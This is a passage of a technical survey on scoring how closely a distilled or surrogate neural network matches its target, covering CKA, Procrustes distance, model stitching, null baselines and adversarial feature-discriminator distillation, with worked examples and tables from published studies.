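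A natural question is how well a linear function of the surrogate's latents can predict the target's. The answer is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_{M}\lVert Z_T - Z_S M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_T\rVert_F^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The matrix $M$ has the same freedom as a linear version of Romero and colleagues' regressor, so $R^2$ ignores any invertible linear change of coordinates. It also ignores anything extra that the surrogate represents, which only a second fit in the other direction would reveal. And the fit must be tested on fresh inputs. A surrogate with 800 units can normally fit any target perfectly on 801 images, whether or not the two have anything in common.

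Cosine similarity makes no such allowance. For each input it is

$$\cos(z_T, z_S) = \frac{z_T \cdot z_S}{\lVert z_T\rVert\,\lVert z_S\rVert}$$

and it ignores only the lengths of the vectors. It requires both layers to have the same width and the same coordinates, so two networks that differ by a rotation can score anything. It can also be high for no good reason. Many networks set negative activations to zero, and two long vectors of unrelated random numbers (drawn from a normal distribution) treated that way have a cosine similarity of about 0.32.

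Linear CKA, which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), lies between these two:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Z_T^\top Z_S\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z_T^\top Z_T\rVert_F\,\lVert Z_S^\top Z_S\rVert_F}$$

CKA, which ranges from 0 to 1, is equivalent to tabulating the inner products between the latents of every pair of inputs for each network, then comparing the two tables. Rotating the latents $Z$ by $R$ leaves their table unchanged, because $(ZR)(ZR)^\top = ZZ^\top$, and a uniform rescaling cancels out. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget training data, gives both proofs.

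The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows the same changes but measures what remains after the best possible rotation or reflection:

$$d = \min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert Z_T - Z_S R\rVert_F^2 = \lVert Z_T\rVert_F^2 + \lVert Z_S\rVert_F^2 - 2\,\lVert Z_T^\top Z_S\rVert_*$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. If both matrices are first scaled to $\lVert Z\rVert_F = 1$, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

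CKA and Procrustes distance have the same invariances but can give very different assessments. Suppose the target's latents vary with strength 10 along one direction and strength 1 along each of 1,000 others, and the surrogate reproduces the strong direction exactly and none of the others. The surrogate then captures 100/1,100 of the variance, so $R^2$ is 0.09 and the Procrustes distance is 1.4 out of a maximum of 2, but CKA is 0.95. CKA is high because, when two representations share their principal directions, it depends on the fourth powers of the strengths. The strong direction therefore contributes 10,000, while all the others together contribute 1,000.

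CKA can also mislead in small samples. For two unrelated sets of random Gaussian vectors with $p$ units each, CKA on $n$ inputs is about $p/(n+p)$. With 1,200 units, CKA is about 0.92 on 100 images and 0.11 on 10,000. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version, which can fall below zero.

CKA can also be low when two networks represent the same information. Suppose both represent the same two independent quantities, but one has ten copies of the first and one of the second, while the other has one copy of the first and ten of the second. CKA is then about 0.2, although each network's latents predict the other's perfectly. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push the score all the way towards zero, and *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent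 neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can also lower it.

### The four inputs, scored

The target's latents in the four-input example were −2, −1, 1 and 2, and its read-out chose a class by their sign. The table scores the shuffled surrogate from that example and two other surrogates. All outputs come from the target's own read-out. For the divergence, the probability of the positive class is the logistic function of the latent $z$, $1/(1+e^{-z})$.

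| Measure | Shuffled: 1, −2, 2, −1 | Swapped within classes: −1, −2, 2, 1 | Sign-flipped: 2, 1, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Divergence | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Mean squared error | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $R^2$ | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

With a single latent dimension, $R^2$ and CKA both reduce to the squared correlation, and cosine similarity is just whether the signs match.

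All the latent measures detect the shuffled surrogate, which a discriminator without access to the inputs could not. The sign-flipped surrogate gets a perfect CKA, though the target's read-out would misclassify all its latents. That score is correct, because the surrogate's latents group the inputs exactly as the target's do, and with its own read-out, $h_S(z) = -z$, the surrogate reproduces every answer. But even with a CKA of 1, anyone who wants to use a direction found in the surrogate on the target would first need to find the rotation between their latent spaces.

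### Do similarity scores track behaviour?

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) treats similarity measures as diagnostic tests. A good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes.

One study tested two measures, CKA and Procrustes distance, on a version of the language model BERT with 12 layers of 768 units. The researchers deleted the principal components of a layer's latents, weakest first, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on what was left to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced latents exceeded the distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. In the last layer, CKA didn't detect the change until 97% of the components had been deleted,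 by which time the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

A third measure, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis that tolerates any invertible linear change, reached it at about 55%. But it failed in the other direction, giving a larger distance between the seventh layers of two differently initialised BERTs than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT.

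Ding and colleagues then quantified the test. In each collection of networks, they picked the one that performed best on a task, measured every other network's distance from it, and calculated the rank correlation between those distances and the gaps in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the networks by distance gave the same ranking as ordering them by performance gap.

| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA |
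|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's starting weights and the layer | Sentiment probe | 0.890 | 0.905 |
| BERT's starting weights and the deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.860 | 0.751 |
| Random seed of BERT's final training stage | Sentences designed to defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.551 | 0.462 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Antonym test | 0.243 | 0.227 |
| Seeds of both training stages | Numerical test | 0.071 | 0.122 |
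| Seed of a CIFAR-10 classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.041 |

In the last four rows, Ding and colleagues computed the distances on familiar data and the performance on unfamiliar data. The third row is encouraging because the measures detected some differences that appeared only on unfamiliar sentences, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The last three rows are worrying. A surrogate that looks close to its target on ordinary inputs may behave quite differently on unusual ones, and in these collections neither measure could identify which networks would. Ding and colleagues suggest that the smaller spread in accuracy may be part of the reason. *ReSi* (2024) has since extended this kind of testing into a larger benchmark, which also includes groups of networks built to be similar or different.

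CKA can also be changed deliberately. Give each latent in the four-input example a second number that the read-out ignores. In the target this number is always 0, and in the surrogate it is 10 for $x_1$ and $x_4$ and 0 for the other two. If the first numbers match exactly, every score matches too, but CKA drops from 1 to 0.10. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found that in many cases they could easily manipulate the CKA between trained networks without substantially changing what the networks did. The low CKA in the four-input example is arguably fair, because the surrogate contains something that the target lacks, but it would mislead a researcher who took it to mean that the surrogate was missing the target's information.

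### Stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's latents. The researcher freezes both networks, feeds the surrogate's latents through a small trainable layer $s$, and passes the result to the target's read-out:

$$\min_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\Big(y_i,\ \text{softmax}\big(h_T(s(g_S(x_i)))\big)\Big)$$

Only $s$ is trained. If the stitched network is about as accurate as the target, the two representations count as functionally similar. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), image networks with the same architecture but different starting weights could often be joined by a single linear layer (plus a constant) with little loss of accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that this kind of similarity is always relative to a task and requires a good stitch in both directions.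 For instance, a surrogate that also represents pen-stroke thickness would stitch into a target that doesn't, and the test would not detect the difference.

Stitching is a lenient measure of fidelity. In the four-input example, the stitch only has to put the latents on the correct side of zero, so a linear stitch with a constant can get three of the four shuffled inputs right even though the shuffled latents have no correlation with the target's.

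Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed how lenient stitching can be. They used MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds, one colour per digit, and trained some networks to classify by shape alone and others by colour alone. On images where colour and shape always matched, stitching the colour network into the shape network gave higher accuracy than the original shape network at every layer they tried. A network trained on plain patches of colour, stitched into a network trained on greyscale digits, classified the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99.0% on digits. Stitching in random vectors also worked, as long as they formed ten clusters.

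This happens because the stitch learns from the labels. It only has to move ten clusters into the ten regions that the receiving network assigns to its classes, whatever the clusters mean. Smith and colleagues acknowledge a possible objection to the later experiments, in which the stitch was solving a task that the receiving network never had. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment with matched colours and shapes, which followed the usual procedure. That experiment failed because no test image had a colour and shape that pointed to different answers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) makes the general point that stitching ignores which inputs each network treats as the same. Here, the colour network treats a 0 and a 7 on red as the same, while the shape network treats two 0s on different backgrounds as the same.

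A stricter version trains the stitch to reproduce the target's latents for the same inputs, and only then passes the stitch's output to the read-out. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found this a good compromise between comparing geometry and comparing behaviour. On the shuffled latents, least squares would give the stitch a slope of zero, so every stitched latent would be 0 and the read-out would have no sign to classify by. This version is the better choice for a surrogate meant to explain its target, because it combines $R^2$ with a check that the predicted part of the latents is the part the target uses.

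### Surrogates that could match their targets and don't

Stanton and colleagues' surrogates often didn't fully agree with their targets, even when they shared the same architecture. Why didn't training find the target's weights, or equivalent ones?

Stanton and colleagues examined this with ResNet-20, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-100. After 300 passes through the training images, the surrogate agreed with the target on 79% of those images, and after 5,000 passes on 83%. They then started the surrogate from a mixture of random weights and the target's final weights. Training still ended in a poor solution when the target's share of the mixture was a quarter or less, but at three-eighths agreement rose to nearly 100%, so a good solution existed that ordinary training from random weights did not reach.

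These surrogates also had high CKA, even though they gave a different answer from the target on almost a quarter of the test images. CKA was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 at the three stages of the network, while agreement with the target was 77% and the mean divergence was 0.84. Starting the surrogate from the target's initial weights raised CKA by about 0.01 and did not change agreement.

More training data helped less than one might expect, because it gives the surrogate more of the target's behaviour to learn from but also makes that behaviour harder to fit. With 50,000 synthetic images added, a ResNet-56 surrogate matched its target on only 95% of its training images, and another, trained on heavily distorted images, matched on just 60%. When the target was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many ways of altering the training images gave 86% agreement on the test set.

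To separate imitation from shared accuracy, Stanton and colleagues also trained surrogates on an independent target and measured their agreement with the original target. It was often nearly as high as that of surrogates trained on the original, so shared accuracy rather than copying explained much of the raw agreement.

*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) later reproduced the gap. Surrogates with the same architecture as their targets never fully agreed with them, though on small datasets the surrogates that agreed more also gained more accuracy.

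### What does transfer

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) came to a more favourable view in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* by examining particular properties instead of overall agreement. They compared each distilled surrogate with one of the same architecture trained only on the labels.

One property was vulnerability to adversarial examples. The test used photographs that had been successfully altered to fool a large network, ResNet-50. These fooled an independent ResNet-18 44% of the time and distilled ResNet-18s 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar experiment with another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent surrogates about equally often, so the distilled surrogate had learned something specific to its own target.

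Another test measured indifference to colour. A target trained on photographs with randomly altered colours gave the same answer to an original and a recoloured photograph 92.5% of the time. The rate was 71.3% for an independent surrogate and 82.1% for a surrogate distilled from the target's scores, even though the distilled surrogate was trained without recoloured images. The rate was considerably lower for a surrogate distilled from a target that had no colour training.

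Ojha and colleagues compared the decision boundaries of a target network and its surrogates. They repeatedly took three images, had the target and a surrogate classify points on the plane through them, and scored the overlap between their classifications, with 1 meaning perfect overlap. The target was trained on plain MNIST digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto photographs, and the surrogates only on the plain digits.

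| Test images | Independent surrogate | Distilled from scores | Distilled from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 |

Matching activations brought the surrogate closest to the target on images not used to train it. In the colour experiment, however, matching a middle layer had little effect, and the benefit grew as the matched layer got closer to the output. Matching also worked less well for some pairs of architectures. When the target was a transformer, which is built very differently from ResNet-18, its adversarial images fooled distilled and independent surrogates about equally.

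Ojha and colleagues use a linear classifier to argue that a target's scores are more informative than true labels. If the target takes $m$ input numbers, true labels only require the surrogate's score to be on the right side of zero, and many classifiers satisfy that. The target's score on each input gives an exact equation in the surrogate's $m$ weights and one bias, so $m+1$ suitable inputs determine the whole classifier, or 785 images for the 784-pixel digits. Deep networks have no such guarantee, and Stanton and colleagues' results show that training can miss an exact solution even when one exists.

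The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Ojha and colleagues also found that distillation barely increased agreement on ordinary ImageNet photographs. An independent surrogate already agreed with the target on at least 75% of those, but on no more than 40% of sketches, where there was far more room to improve. Distillation moves a surrogate towards its target, sometimes a long way, but it closed only about half the gap in indifference to colour and made the surrogate vulnerable to only a few more percent of the target's adversarial images. That may be enough for someone who wants a better small model, but anyone using the surrogate to explain the target would be studying a model that still differs from it in ways they haven't measured.

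### A score needs a baseline

Whether a fidelity score is good depends on which inputs it covers and what a poor surrogate would have scored. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, builds both into the definition. Let $p_T(x)$ and $p_S(x)$ be the probabilities that the two models give to one of two classes, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs that the explanation is supposed to cover. The disagreement is

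$$D_\mu(S, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\big(p_S(x) - p_T(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

and the skill of the surrogate, relative to a reference predictor $r$, is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(S, T)}{D_\mu(r, T)}$$

A skill of 1 means exact agreement, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse.

Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional problem and chose 50 points close to its decision boundary. Around each point he scattered random inputs and fitted a simple logistic model to the network's outputs, as many explanation methods do. He measured the model's skill relative to a reference that always gave the network's average probability in that neighbourhood. The mean skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. The overall figure was higher because it mostly reflected inputs far from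 that point. Only 4.3% of the random inputs fell within 0.3 of it, while 78.3% fell more than 0.7 away, where the simple model fitted better.

The same formula can be applied to Ojha and colleagues' boundary results if disagreement is 1 minus the overlap and the independent surrogate is the reference. Score distillation then has a skill of 0.26 on plain digits and 0.44 on coloured backgrounds, even though its overlap is much higher on the plain digits (0.934, compared with 0.671). Activation matching has a skill of 0.24 on plain digits and 0.65 on coloured backgrounds.

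How good a fidelity score looks depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. A constant guess is easy to beat, and an independently trained network is harder. A surrogate distilled from a different target, as in Stanton and colleagues' control, is probably the fairest of the three, because it had all the general benefits of distillation without any contact with the target being copied. Latent measures need a reference just as much. Kornblith and colleagues found that the CKA between separately trained networks approaches 1 as their layers get wider.

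### Null comparisons and identifiability

In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning it with MRI. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions because they hadn't corrected for the number of locations in the brain they had tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on explaining neural networks has a worse form of this problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

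The proposed safeguard is to run the full analysis on such null networks too. If the real network scores $F$ and $B$ null networks score $F_1, \dots, F_B$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : F_b \ge F\}}{B + 1}$$

estimates how often a score that high would arise with nothing to find. With 20 null networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one test, a linear probe predicted from BERT's latents whether film reviews were positive. It did far better than guessing at every layer, but it wasn't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In another test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers gave significantly better results than the random copies. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what training added to a layer. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already present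 in the vectors that represent individual words.

The paper says that tests against random weights are a low bar in general, and this applies to surrogates too. A more demanding null would be a set of surrogates distilled from other targets with the same architecture and data. According to the paper, most null comparisons need little compute because they reuse an existing network, but this one would need more because each null surrogate requires its own training run and probably its own target. Passing the test would show that the surrogate had learned something specific to its target, but not that it had learned enough.

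*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate $e$ that must answer questions $q$ about the original system, such as what the network would output if someone switched off a certain unit. Its error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\Big[D\big(q(\text{system}),\, S_e(q)\big)\Big]$$

where $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer, $\mu$ says how often each question comes up, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest possible error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. If several candidates tie, more data of the same kind won't separate them, and the *Dead Salmons* recommendation is to report the whole set.

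In the four-input example, the size of that set depends on the measure. Matching the distribution of latents leaves all 24 arrangements tied. Full top-1 agreement through the target's own read-out leaves four. A perfect CKA, Procrustes distance or $R^2$ leaves two, the correct arrangement and its mirror image. A squared error of zero leaves only the correct arrangement. A divergence of zero does too, because the logistic function gives every latent a different probability.

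Surrogates that give different explanations also tie on fidelity in practice. Burger explained a model of census data at 250 points, fitting simple surrogates to several differently drawn samples around each one. Shuffling the features in the sample changed which feature was most important in 20% of cases, and simply redrawing the sample changed it in 8%. Shuffling raised the average disagreement with the model only from 0.0064 to 0.0066, so a user could not have relied on fidelity scores to decide which explanation to believe.

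Whether a tie in fidelity scores matters depends on what the surrogate is for. The mirror-image surrogate still shows which inputs the target treats as similar, but it is wrong every time it is used to predict the effect of raising an activation in the target.

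## Feature maps of image classifiers matched by a discriminator

In 2020 Chung and colleagues trained image classifiers with discriminators on their internal activations. The discriminators made the networks more accurate, but the networks' activations, compared image by image, were about as different as those of networks trained without a discriminator.

### Two networks and two discriminators

Each layer of a convolutional image classifier outputs a feature map, a stack of small grids called channels that each show where in the image some pattern occurs. Chung and colleagues used the feature map of the last convolutional layer, from which the read-out computes the class scores. In ResNet-32, one of their smaller networks, this map has 64 channels of 8 by 8, or 4,096 numbers per image.

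Neither network was a finished target. Both started untrained and learned from each other, which is called online distillation, and each had its own discriminator. Network 1's discriminator, $D_1$, learned to output 1 for the feature maps of network 2 and 0 for those of network 1, while network 1 learned to make it output 1:

$$L_{D_1} = \big(1 - D_1(g_2(x))\big)^2 + D_1(g_1(x))^2, \qquad L_{g_1} = \big(1 - D_1(g_1(x))\big)^2$$

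Network 2 and $D_2$ used the same losses with the roles reversed. The losses use squared errors where Goodfellow and colleagues used logarithms, but the optimal discriminator is still $p_2/(p_1+p_2)$. They still ignore which image a feature map came from. Chung and colleagues counted that as an advantage because it suits federated learning, in which several parties train models together without pooling their data. It is a weakness when the goal is to copy a network's latents, because two networks can have the same distribution of feature maps and still produce different feature maps for the same image.

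Some pairs had unequal widths, such as the "wide" residual networks WRN-16-2 and WRN-16-4, the second of which has twice as many channels. For these, a transfer layer (a convolution, a normalisation step and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero) changes the number of channels before the discriminator receives the maps. Because this layer is trainable, it can do some of the matching itself. Balachandran and Prashant (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, found an extreme case with a regressor like that of Romero and colleagues. When they froze the surrogate so that it could not learn, the matching loss still fell from 0.175 to 0.0073, because the regressor could lower it by outputting values near zero.

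Chung and colleagues also trained both networks on the true labels and on each other's scores, softened at a temperature of 3. The adversarial loss needed much smaller steps than these output losses, so they gave it a separate optimiser. For each batch of 128 images, they first updated the networks on the output losses, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. They then updated them on the adversarial loss, with a different algorithm (Adam) and an initial rate of 0.00002.

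### Where the accuracy came from

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs and over the two networks in each pair. Every row includes training on the true labels.

| Training | ResNet-32 | WRN-16-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69.38% | 71.07% |
| Direct L1 matching of feature maps | 66.82% | 69.88% |
| Direct L1 matching and output distillation | 70.16% | 68.95% |
| Discriminators only | 70.09% | 71.94% |
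| Output distillation only | 73.38% | 74.81% |
| Discriminators and output distillation | 74.03% | 75.33% |

The full method raised ResNet-32's accuracy by 4.65 points. Output distillation alone raised it by 4.00 points and the discriminators alone by 0.71, so adding the discriminators to output distillation gained only 0.65 points. The discriminators helped small networks more when they were paired with larger ones. Across seven pairs of networks of different sizes, the smaller network scored 1.15 points higher on average than under deep mutual learning, an earlier online method that distills only outputs, and the larger network scored 0.25 points higher.

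ResNet-32 did worse with direct matching than when trained alone. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the fact that each network's target kept changing during training, and their figures support this explanation. When they used a finished WRN-16-2 as a frozen target for another WRN-16-2, direct matching with output distillation gave 73.11%, which is 2.04 points better than training alone. When two networks learned together, the same losses gave a result 2.12 points worse than training alone. The experiment is therefore not evidence against regression onto a frozen classifier's activations. The full adversarial method was more accurate than the frozen-target version, at 75.33%, but it used online training, and Chung and colleagues did not try their discriminators with a frozen target.

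### How alike the feature maps became

After training, Chung and colleagues compared the two networks' feature maps. In this table, "output distillation" means deep mutual learning, which reached 73.40% with ResNet-32, almost the same as in the ablation above.

| Pair | Training | Cosine similarity | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-32s | L1 and output distillation | 0.996 | 0.084 | 0.194 |
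| | Output distillation | 0.242 | 1.266 | 6.010 |
| | Discriminators and output distillation | 0.255 | 1.411 | 6.931 |
| Two WRN-16-2s | L1 and output distillation | 0.996 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| | Output distillation | 0.228 | 0.989 | 3.527 |
| | Discriminators and output distillation | 0.214 | 1.001 | 3.639 |
| WRN-16-2 and WRN-28-2 | L1 and output distillation | 0.982 | 0.066 | 0.292 |
| | Output distillation | 0.200 | 0.800 | 2.489 |
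| | Discriminators and output distillation | 0.197 | 0.864 | 2.891 |

The discriminators served only to make the feature maps alike, but they raised the cosine similarity of the ResNet-32 pair by just 0.013 and lowered it slightly for the other two pairs. Both distances increased for all three pairs.

Chung and colleagues welcomed this result because they wanted each network to learn from its partner without losing the features it had found itself. They argue that direct matching made the two networks identical, so neither could learn anything more from the other. Their goal is reasonable for improving accuracy, but the directly matched pair, though less accurate, would have been much better for a researcher who wanted to infer one network's features from the other's.

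Even the two directly matched ResNet-32s were not quite identical. Averaging their predictions gave 72.44%, against a mean of 70.16% for the networks separately. Averaging can change an answer only where the two networks disagree, so they must have disagreed on at least 2.3% of the test images despite a cosine similarity of 0.996. Each network still had its own read-out, and different read-outs can produce different answers from nearly equal latents. Averaging gained 1.6 points for the adversarial pair and 1.5 for the pair with output distillation only, so by this rough test the discriminators added little diversity either.

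### Does a low cosine mean a poor copy?

Cosine similarity depends on coordinates, so it could be low even if two networks store the same patterns, because their channels may be in a different order. The discriminator can detect some reordering because it receives the channels in a fixed order. If channel 5 is often active in one network and seldom in the other, the discriminator can use that difference to tell them apart. But two channels can be active equally often and still respond to different things.

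The figures also lack a baseline. After a ReLU, even unrelated random vectors score about 0.32, although the score would be lower for real feature maps if they are sparser. Chung and colleagues did not report the cosine for two independently trained networks, so readers can't tell from the table whether 0.25 reflects any resemblance. One could check by comparing one network's map of a photograph with the other network's map of a different photograph. If that score were also about 0.25, the cosine would contain no information about individual images.

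Networks can be similar even when their individual activations don't match. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* compared distilled image classifiers with their targets both unit by unit and with CKA, which ignores rotations. The unit comparison was inconclusive, but CKA was higher for surrogates distilled from scores alone than for ones trained on labels, especially when the surrogate had only a small part of the training data. The effect isn't general, since in language models CKA was often lower after distillation than without it. Chung and colleagues did not report CKA, and their two low cosines may miss a good deal of similarity, possibly more in one pair than in the other.

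Their Grad-CAM results are less affected by the coordinate problem. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that contributed most to a network's answer. It adds up the channels, weighted by their effect on the class score, so reordering the channels along with the read-out leaves the picture unchanged. It highlighted the same regions for the directly matched networks but different regions for the adversarially trained ones. The different regions suggest that an explanation of one network would have been wrong about the other. However, this evidence consists of pictures for a limited number of test images, with no score for the overlap.

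The networks were also peers. Each was trained to match the other while learning the labels, and the adversarial updates were small. A surrogate trained only to match one frozen target might match it more closely.

Debiased CKA on the test images would show whether the discriminators made these representations more alike, if it were computed for pairs trained with discriminators, pairs trained with output distillation only, and pairs trained independently. Without the debiasing, unrelated random vectors of this size would score about 0.29. If the adversarial pair scored clearly higher than the other two, the discriminators had transferred something that cosine similarity missed. If it scored the same as the output-distillation pair, the discriminators had raised accuracy in some other way. The test would have to be repeated with a frozen target before it applied to surrogates. Even a high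 CKA would not rule out the kind of failure found in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*. The stricter form of stitching, trained to reproduce the target's latents, would test for much of what CKA misses.

### Discriminators with a frozen target

In *Adversarial Network Compression*, Belagiannis, Farshad and Galasso (2018) trained a 20-layer surrogate to imitate a frozen 164-layer target with about ten times as many parameters. They used no true labels, so no training signal corrected mistakes the surrogate copied from the target. The discriminator received the pooled features just before the read-out, and a second loss penalised the squared difference between the two models' scores. They point out that the adversarial loss alone doesn't force the surrogate as close as possible to the target, so they kept the second loss.

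On CIFAR-100 the squared difference alone gave an error of 32.79%. Adding a discriminator raised it to 34.10%, because the discriminator learned to separate the two networks' features too easily. To weaken the discriminator, Belagiannis and colleagues also trained it on surrogate features labelled as the target's, and the error fell to 32.45%. They had tried ten discriminator designs and kept the one with the lowest error. Eight of the ten did worse than the squared difference alone, so part of the 0.34-point gain may be luck in choosing among them. On CIFAR-10 the error fell further, from 9.07% to 8.08%.

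Belagiannis and colleagues report errors and model sizes but not how similar the two networks are. On CIFAR-100, the target's error was 27.76% and the surrogate's was 32.45%, so the two could agree on anywhere from 40% to 95% of the test images. They report that the discriminator eventually learned to tell the networks apart even with the handicap, so the features never became indistinguishable. However, Arjovsky and Bottou show that a discriminator can tell two sets of vectors apart even when they are very close.

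*MEAL* (Shen, He and Xue, 2018) aimed to compress a group of classifiers into one. Each training step picked one of several frozen targets at random, and the surrogate had to match its softened scores and its activations at the end of each block of layers. Each block had its own discriminator, with three for the CIFAR networks and five for ImageNet. In a test on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 as both target and surrogate, the error was 6.34% when training with labels, 6.18% with distillation on scores, 6.10% with the intermediate layers added and 5.83% with the discriminators added as well. The choice of accompanying loss mattered more than the discriminators. With L1 distance in place of cross-entropy, the version with intermediate layers and discriminators had an error of 7.57%, worse than training with labels.

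Shen and colleagues didn't measure how closely the surrogate resembled its targets either. They plotted the surrogate's features in two dimensions beside those of an ordinarily trained network and judged the surrogate's to be better, but they didn't plot any target's features for comparison. It is also unclear what a faithful surrogate of several targets would be, because different classifiers assign different latents to the same photograph and one surrogate can't reproduce them all.

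### Later uses of feature discriminators

Discriminators that work on features are now common in the distillation of image generators. Diffusion models and their relatives turn random noise into a picture over many steps, and distillation trains a surrogate to do it in a few. *SD3.5-Flash* (Bandyopadhyay, Entezari et al., 2025) distills a 2.5-billion-parameter generator, the target, from 50 steps to four or two. Its discriminator consists of small networks, called heads, attached to seven layers of a third network, the proxy, which starts as a copy of the target and keeps training on the surrogate's pictures. The proxy processes noisy versions of pictures from both generators, and the heads learn to identify which generator made each picture from the proxy's activations. Training updates the heads ten times for every update of the surrogate and occasionally resets them at random to prevent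 overfitting.

This method differs from Chung and colleagues', although both apply a discriminator to features. It uses the proxy's activations only as a detailed description of the finished pictures, and never compares the surrogate's own activations with the target's. Even a perfect result would show only that the surrogate's pictures, as a collection, were like the target's. An exact copy was not the aim either. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues report that 124 human raters preferred the surrogate's image quality to that of its 50-step target. Without the adversarial loss, training became unstable and the pictures were poor.

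Other generators differ mainly in which network supplies the features and which pictures count as real. According to *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, LADD takes features from a pretrained diffusion network, and the video generator OSV uses first real videos and then the target's videos as its reference. *Adversarial Concept Distillation for One-Step Diffusion Personalization* (2025) builds its discriminators on DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained image networks. Its adversarial loss trains the surrogate to resemble real photographs, and only the separate pointwise losses train it to match the target's output.

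In recent work on classifiers, "adversarial distillation" can refer to methods without a discriminator. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the term for teaching a surrogate to withstand adversarial examples, and shows that this can fail when the target relies on features the surrogate cannot represent. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* treats this kind of training as a separate branch from methods that use a discriminator.

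Several recent studies match classifiers' features with fixed formulas instead of a discriminator. Balachandran and Prashant matched attention maps, which record how strongly each part of an image activates a layer, on CIFAR-100. On each of 2,025 correctly classified test images, their surrogate's attention map was closer to the target's than that of a surrogate distilled from scores alone. On a selection of those images, the mean error was about 32 times smaller. Yet the attention-matched surrogate's accuracy was 0.24 points lower, averaged over three runs. Chung and colleagues had found higher accuracy without closer feature maps, so neither accuracy nor the closeness of the maps can be inferred from the other.

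CKA has become a common check. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) calls it a standardised way to measure distillation fidelity and applies it to surrogates of CLIP. When a larger target produced a worse surrogate than a smaller target did, that surrogate also had a lower CKA with its target. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) trains an image classifier on a loss based on CKA. This loss allows the surrogate's coordinates to differ from the target's, much as a discriminator was meant to allow some freedom, but it still compares the two networks on the same images. In the paper's ImageNet tests, the CKA loss outperformed direct L2 matching, attention matching and a loss on the relations between images, without adding trainable parameters.

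## Text embeddings matched without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called vec2vec to text encoders rather than classifiers. A text encoder has no classes to choose between. It turns a passage into a vector, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. vec2vec translates the embeddings of one encoder, the source, into the space of another, the destination. Chung and colleagues could run both of their networks on the same photographs, but vec2vec has only vectors from the source encoder. It cannot query that encoder and does not have the texts behind the vectors.

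Jha and colleagues consider a thief who has stolen a database of embeddings from an unknown encoder and knows only a general fact about the texts, such as that they are in English. The thief can also run a different encoder. Once the stolen embeddings are translated into that encoder's space, tools built for it can extract information about the texts. The source encoder corresponds to the target classifier and the destination encoder to the surrogate, but vec2vec leaves both unchanged and trains a translator between them.

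### Adapters, discriminators and three further losses

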